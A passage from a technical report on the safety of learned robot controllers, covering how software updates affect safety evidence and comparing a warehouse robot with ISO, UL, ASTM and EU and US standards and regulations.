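The researchers tested each new version in isolation, then ran it in shadow mode, where it made decisions but didn't control the robot. Shadow runs revealed 40 percent of the harmful changes that the isolated tests had missed. Returning to the old version after a problem worked in only 79.8 percent of cases, so the supplier should rehearse the switch back while the robots are parked.

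How much evidence an update invalidates depends on what the update changes. In a Simplex design, a new controller does not invalidate the proof about the override, but it may invalidate other evidence.

| Change | Evidence that can remain | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the arm's model | Stopping distances; proof of the override | Calibration of the failure detector; tests of stops during tasks |
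| New person-detection network | Braking tests; hardware failure rates | Miss rates at the site; failure-free hours that relied on the old network |
| New threshold in the monitor | Hardware failure rates | Distance calculation; tests with a dummy |
| Operating-system update | Braking distance once the brakes are on | Reaction times; watchdog and fault-injection tests |
| Heavier bins | Proof of the monitor's logic | Braking tests; every distance that depends on them |

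When the monitor's software changes, failure-free operating hours are the hardest evidence to replace. If the supplier replaces the person-detection network every month, a hundred robots working ten hours a night log only about 30,000 hours with each version. Even if none of them fails dangerously in that time, those hours can only show that the rate is below one dangerous failure in 10,000 hours, which is a hundred times the SIL 2 limit. The supplier can avoid this problem by keeping the protective stop on separate hardware and software that rarely change, so that it keeps accumulating failure-free hours while the learned parts improve.

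## Comparing the robot with standards and law

Few site managers will read failure rates and fault-injection logs themselves. More often, the supplier gives them a declaration that the robot conforms to certain standards, and they have to judge how much of that evidence the declaration can replace. Standards are mostly voluntary, but the European Union formally recognises some, called harmonised standards, for particular laws. If a manufacturer follows one, the authorities presume that the machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

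### Removing a hazard before monitoring it

Machine safety standards rank the ways of reducing a risk, and EU law uses the same order. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, requires manufacturers first to eliminate hazards through design or, where that is impossible, to minimise the risks. They must then take protective measures against the risks that remain. Finally, they must inform users of any risks still left and of any training or protective equipment needed.

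A runtime monitor is a protective measure, so it comes after safer design in priority. The designers of the warehouse robot should first ask whether it needs to travel at 1.5 metres per second. At 0.5 metres per second, it would hit someone with a ninth of the energy, whether or not its scanner was working. A lighter body and rounded edges also reduce harm without relying on detection. The monitor then addresses the remaining risk to people who cross the robot's path. Warning lights and floor markings come last because they work only if people notice and obey them.

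A supplier may keep the higher speed if a slower robot couldn't do the job. But a good monitor doesn't justify leaving in place a hazard that a design change would remove.

### What a declaration of conformity shows

A declaration of conformity shows that the manufacturer has assessed the risks and takes responsibility for meeting the requirements, but not necessarily that anyone else has checked. The regulation's recitals, which explain its purpose, leave this assessment to the manufacturer because it knows the design best. Independent bodies must take part only for some listed categories of product.

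EU law also covers machines that are dangerous even if they meet every safety requirement. A national authority that finds one must require the company to remove the risk, withdraw the product or recall it. The regulation accepts that manufacturers may not be able to meet every objective with current technology, but the design must then come as close as possible to meeting them.

A declaration of conformity applies to a stated use, so the warehouse robot's declaration could be correct and still assume trained staff, a dry floor and full lighting. The manager should check which edition of each standard the supplier used, whether that edition covers this robot, and which conditions of use the supplier assumed. The list of remaining risks in the instructions may be more useful than the declaration, because it shows what the protective measures don't cover.

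### Arms and mobile machines in workplaces

The international standards body ISO published a new edition of ISO 10218, its standard for industrial robots, in February 2025. Part 1 treats the robot as an incomplete machine (ISO, 2025) and doesn't apply where the public or non-working adults have access. Part 2 covers the finished application, including the gripper, the load and the surroundings, so certifying the arm alone leaves much of the risk unassessed.

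People may share the arm's space if safety functions keep the required separation or limit the force of contact. The standard also requires protective and emergency stops. Nobody has to watch a fenced arm continuously, and it is probably the easiest robot to leave alone at night, because the fence keeps people out without having to recognise them and opening the gate stops the arm.

In the United States, ANSI/A3 R15.08 covers industrial mobile robots. ANSI, the American standards institute, explains that its three parts divide the work among three parties:

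- Part 1 is for the manufacturer, who must document the environment in which the robot operates with acceptable risk. ANSI reaffirmed it in 2026 without changing the technical content of 2020, so it predates vision-language-action models.
- Part 2, from 2023, is for the company that adapts robots to a site or combines them into a fleet.
- Part 3 covers the duties of the user, here the site manager. Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026) reported its publication in September.

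Part 1 is meant mainly for structured or semi-structured sites where people have been trained to work with the robots. A contract cleaner on a first night shift may not have had this training, so the manager would have to train the cleaner or keep the robots out of the aisles where the cleaner works.

ISO 3691-4, the international standard for driverless industrial trucks, requires them to detect people in their path and to brake if power or control fails. Its detection tests use two cylinders, one 200 millimetres thick lying across the path and one 70 millimetres thick standing upright. A scanner mounted 150 millimetres above the floor would detect both but could miss an arm stretched out on the floor, so a truck can pass these tests and still fail the test with a dummy on the floor.

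ISO is revising the 2023 edition of ISO 3691-4. DIN's *ISO/DIS 3691-4* (2026) lists a June draft that was open for public comment until 9 September. The supplier first has to determine whether the warehouse robot counts as a truck. If it doesn't, the matching international standard would be ISO 26058-1, which ISO still listed as a working draft in June. ISO is also drafting a common standard for industrial and service robots, ISO 25874, which was at the same early stage in April.

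### Service robots among the public

ISO 13482 covers robots that work among people outside industry. The 2014 edition deals with personal care robots, such as machines that fetch objects for someone at home. Its replacement, a final draft of which was in the approval phase in June 2026, covers personal and commercial service robots. It bases its requirements on the conditions under which a robot and a person may touch, and adds guidance on functional safety.

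The warehouse robot must never touch anyone while moving, but a robot that helps someone out of a chair has to touch them, so its monitor must limit force as well as distance. Its designers also can't assume that the person has had training or is an adult.

A draft of the revision, CEN's *prEN ISO 13482* (2024), contained no requirements for robots in road traffic or for carrying people. A pavement delivery robot therefore needs other rules for crossing roads, where a badly chosen stop is most dangerous.

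### Humanoids and other robots that balance

None of these standards fully covers a robot that needs power to stay upright. In a 2025 notice about a proposed new standard, MTA, a British trade association for manufacturing technology, said that ISO 3691-4 excludes such robots, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial sites.

ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap for robots on legs or balancing wheels. In June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation. A draft for public comment normally follows before publication. A European project to adopt the standard began in January, according to DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*.

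Even when finished, the standard will apply only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It leaves out robots whose speed and direction a person fully controls, and Part 2 will cover installing the robots on a site. Until the standard is published, a supplier can't point to a published ISO standard written for a humanoid that might fall on a warehouse worker. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and also found that work on standards lagged behind the technology.

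China has moved faster. Its first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027. Five set out technical requirements, covering the general framework, perception, decision-making, motion control and handling of objects, and the sixth covers a simulated test platform. In Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), E Lei, who heads standards work at the centre that led the drafting of the motion-control part, explains some of the figures:

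| Subject | Figure in the standards |
|---|---|
| Speed near people | At most 0.5 m/s (recommended) |
| Updates on the robot's own posture and joints | At least 200 per second |
| Calculating a whole-body movement | At most 20 milliseconds |
| Grasping rigid objects with one arm | At least 90 percent success |
| Grasping soft or fragile objects | At least 85 percent success |
| Extracting and combining information | At least 95 percent accuracy |

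The newspaper calls the speed limit a safety red line, although it is only a recommendation. The limit also addresses only part of the danger. At 0.5 metres per second, the 129 kg Digit 5 would have about 16 joules of kinetic energy, far less than it would release if it collapsed. The limit does not replace a separation distance either. With the warehouse robot's delay and brakes, a machine moving at 0.5 metres per second would still need about 1.3 metres of separation to stop before contact with a person walking towards it.

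E Lei describes the figures as minimums and says one aim is to make companies' products comparable. They are more useful for that than for showing that a robot can work unattended. A robot that grasps rigid objects on 90 percent of attempts would fail 100 times in 1,000 picks a night, compared with one failure in the warehouse example.

### Standards written for autonomy

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, was written mainly for driverless vehicles. The first edition appeared in 2020 and the third in 2023. Philip Koopman, who criticized Waymo's handling of the San Francisco power cut, led the drafting of the first edition. The standard requires a safety case and an independent assessment for a product that operates without human supervision. It also lists many hazards and pitfalls that the developer must address or justify leaving out. But it sets no acceptable accident rate,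 so a company can follow it and still accept a risk that others would reject.

UL 4600 also extends monitoring to the safety case. A developer links claims to safety performance indicators, measurements with thresholds. For the warehouse robot, one claim might be that every protective stop leaves at least the calculated gap. If a stop leaves less, the claim is false, even if nobody was hurt, and the developer has to find out why. This monitoring catches errors in the safety case that the robot's own monitor might miss.

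ASTM F3269, first published in 2017 and revised in 2021, is a standard for runtime assurance in aircraft. It follows the Simplex pattern and requires strong evidence mainly for the monitor, the switch and the fallback controller. A robot supplier could use the same structure, but would still have to calculate the robot's recoverable set and test its brakes.

For AI inside safety functions, ISO and IEC published a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, in 2024. It sorts AI by its use, such as making decisions within a safety function or only influencing one indirectly. It also divides the technology into three classes:

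- Class I: engineers can apply existing functional safety standards.
- Class II: the existing standards don't fit fully, but engineers can identify further methods that make up the difference.
- Class III: no known set of methods is enough.

A camera network that decides when to stop the warehouse robot is part of the safety function. An arm controller is not part of it if a separate monitor can always override the controller, although the controller's behaviour affects how often the monitor has to act. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, gives guidance but sets no requirements, so a supplier can't certify a neural network against it. ISO and IEC have been developing the TS 22440 series to provide requirements.

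### Prescribed requirements or an argued safety case

ISO 3691-4 mostly prescribes what a machine must do, while UL 4600 requires the developer to argue that a particular product is safe. Prescribed requirements are easier to check because two inspectors using the same test cylinders should reach the same result, and a supplier can't use argument to overcome a failed test. The requirements also preserve lessons from accidents that a new company might not know about.

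A safety case is more vulnerable to wishful thinking. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case should have identified the fire hazard, but that the people who prepared it had largely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

Supporters of safety cases can point to another disaster, the 1988 explosion of the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167 people. The public inquiry recommended that operators make a safety case for each installation, because following detailed rules had not made them examine how a major accident could unfold. The same argument applies to new kinds of robot. A rule written for wheeled trucks does not cover whether a humanoid can sit down before its battery runs out, and a truck can pass every prescribed test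 and still block a fire door.

The warehouse robot needs both prescribed tests and a safety argument from its supplier. Prescribed tests suit the scanner, the brakes and the stop circuit, which engineers understand well. The supplier has to argue for the rest, for example that a remote person can answer in time and that the night shift resembles the conditions in which the camera network was tested. Someone who gains nothing from the sale should then try to refute that argument.

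### The EU Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Machines that manufacturers placed on the market under the directive before that date can still be sold, so a manager who takes delivery in early 2027 should check which law the supplier followed.

The regulation defines autonomous mobile machinery as machinery with a mode in which it ensures all its essential safety functions without permanent interaction from an operator. Such a machine must work in an enclosed zone surrounded by guards or protective devices, carry devices that detect people, animals and obstacles, or do both if the risk assessment requires it. Its brakes must be safe on every floor and slope, and with every load, that the manufacturer allows. So if the instructions permit wet floors, the supplier can't rely on the stopping distance for a dry floor.

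The rules on supervision matter most to a manager who wants to leave the robot alone. "Where relevant", the machine must have a supervisory function, which the regulation defines as remote surveillance that is not permanent. It works as follows:

- The supervisor receives a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, and alerts about dangerous or unforeseen situations that need intervention.
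- The supervisor can only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state.
- These actions are possible only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or through cameras, and the protective devices are working.
- The machine's control system carries out the safety functions itself, even when the supervisor gives an order.
- If the supervisory function is not active, the machine must not be able to operate.

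These rules don't require anyone to watch the robot all night, but it is doubtful whether a robot that needs a supervisory function may run with nobody on call. The regulation doesn't specify when the function is relevant, how quickly the supervisor must respond, how many robots one person may supervise, or whether "active" means a working connection or a person at the other end. Since the alerts concern situations that need a person's intervention, the cautious reading is that someone must be able to receive them and act.

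Taken literally, the third rule would also prevent a remote supervisor from stopping a robot whose scanner had failed. The robot has to stop by itself in that case, because the moving parts must stop when any component of a protective device fails. A design like Safe-ROS, in which the robot keeps driving if its monitor crashes, would have trouble meeting that requirement. A suction gripper that drops a jar in a power cut would conflict with the requirement that a loss of power must not make the machine drop what it is holding.

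Under the regulation, designers must also avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", which counts against a plan to have one guard watch camera images all night.

### Safety components that learn

The Machinery Regulation requires an independent body to take part in assessing safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The same applies to systems of this kind built into a machine. For conventional devices that detect people, manufacturers can do the assessment themselves if they fully apply suitable harmonised standards.

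The European Union regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". The term could cover only systems that keep learning after release, or any system whose behaviour came from training, even if the supplier has since frozen the network. The recitals describe machinery that can learn to perform new actions, which fits the narrower reading better. The difference may not matter much at first for a camera system sold to detect people, because without a harmonised standard for its AI, the manufacturer would probably need an independent assessment either way.

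The requirements for the finished machine are clearer. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, including while the machine is learning. A monitor that gradually raised its own threshold to reduce false alarms could violate this requirement. The control system of a self-evolving machine must also keep the machine within its defined task and space, and people must always be able to correct the machine.

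Manufacturers must enable software-based safety systems in self-evolving machines to keep data on their safety-related decisions for a year, and all control systems to keep a log of safety software versions for five years. These records serve only to demonstrate conformity when a national authority asks. A manager who wants to use the data to investigate near misses should put that in the contract.

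Updates the manufacturer planned belong in the original risk assessment. A change the manufacturer did not plan can count as a substantial modification if it adds a hazard or raises a risk enough to require certain new protective measures. Whoever makes such a change has to carry out a new conformity assessment, which could be the site manager if they fit an arm to the warehouse robot, for instance.

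### The AI Act after the 2026 amendment

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, applies its strictest duties to high-risk systems. These include AI that performs a safety function in certain regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, changed how those duties apply to machinery.

*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational-risk body EUROGIP, reports that the AI Act's technical duties for high-risk AI no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. This is meant to spare manufacturers two overlapping assessments of the same machine. In the meantime, manufacturers may use harmonised standards written for the AI Act, but no harmonised standard yet covers AI under the Machinery Regulation itself.

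For about 18 months, the Machinery Regulation may apply without the additional AI requirements. Its own safety requirements, including those on detection, supervision and records, remain in force. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises that manufacturers must meanwhile base their risk assessments on current technical standards, and should consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability.

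Trade unionists object to the delay. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) describes a hypothetical forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. The emergency brake never engages, and the driver has no record of whether the sensors or the training data caused the failure. Ståhl and Romani argue that standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee.

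Their forklift example resembles the warehouse robot's blind corner, and the new record-keeping rules only partly address the problem. If the forklift's AI counts as self-evolving, its safety system will have to keep data, but the rule gives the driver no right to see them. Supporters of the amendment can reply that it moves the duties rather than removing them. EUROGIP adds that the result will depend on what the Commission writes.

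### Workplace and product rules in the United States

The United States has no general counterpart to the EU's assessment of machinery before sale. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has no standard specifically for robots. It relies on general rules, such as those on guarding machines and cutting their power during maintenance, and on the employer's duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury. R15.08 is voluntary, but after an accident it can serve as evidence that the industry knew of a hazard and had a way to reduce it. The manager who decides to run the robots unattended therefore bears much of the legal burden.

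The Consumer Product Safety Commission mostly acts on home robots after they go on sale. Companies must report defects that could create a substantial hazard, and the commission can seek a recall. The federal vehicle regulator and the states oversee road vehicles, while states and cities set rules for pavement robots.

Le Fil Robotique's *Les restrictions de la FCC sur les robots pourraient accélérer le passage* (2026) reports that in July the Federal Communications Commission added foreign-made advanced robots to its list of technologies that pose an unacceptable security risk. New models can't get the authorisation they generally need for import or sale. The commission's concern is national security, including the detailed information such robots can collect about their surroundings, so an authorisation is not evidence that a robot will stop for a person.

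### Which texts apply to which robot

The table lists the main standards and laws for each type of robot as of late 2026. National rules on workplaces, products and traffic also apply.

| Robot | Main texts | Remaining gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed arm in a workplace | ISO 10218-1 and -2:2025; EU Machinery Regulation | No settled way to certify learned perception in a safety function |
| Wheeled warehouse robot | ISO 3691-4 if it counts as a truck; R15.08 in the US; EU Machinery Regulation | ISO 26058-1 is only a working draft; response times and staffing for remote supervision remain open |
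| Wheeled robot with an arm | R15.08; ISO 10218 for guidance on the arm; EU Machinery Regulation | ISO 10218-1 excludes mobile platforms; no agreed test for detectors that predict dropped objects |
| Pavement delivery robot | ISO 13482 for contact with people; EU Machinery Regulation, except for risks from road traffic | Road crossings, and where to stop when the robot can't continue |
| Humanoid in a warehouse | ISO 25785-1 once published; EU Machinery Regulation; China's humanoid standards from April 2027 | No published ISO standard for falls and safe stops on industrial sites |
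| Humanoid in a home | ISO 13482; China's humanoid standards from April 2027; consumer product law | ISO 25785-1 excludes homes; the EU Machinery Regulation excludes many household appliances, and it is unclear whether a humanoid is one; children and visitors have no training |
| Driverless car | UL 4600; vehicle and traffic law | UL 4600 sets no acceptable accident rate |
| Aircraft with a learned controller | ASTM F3269; aviation law | The developer must still prove the recovery manoeuvre for each aircraft |
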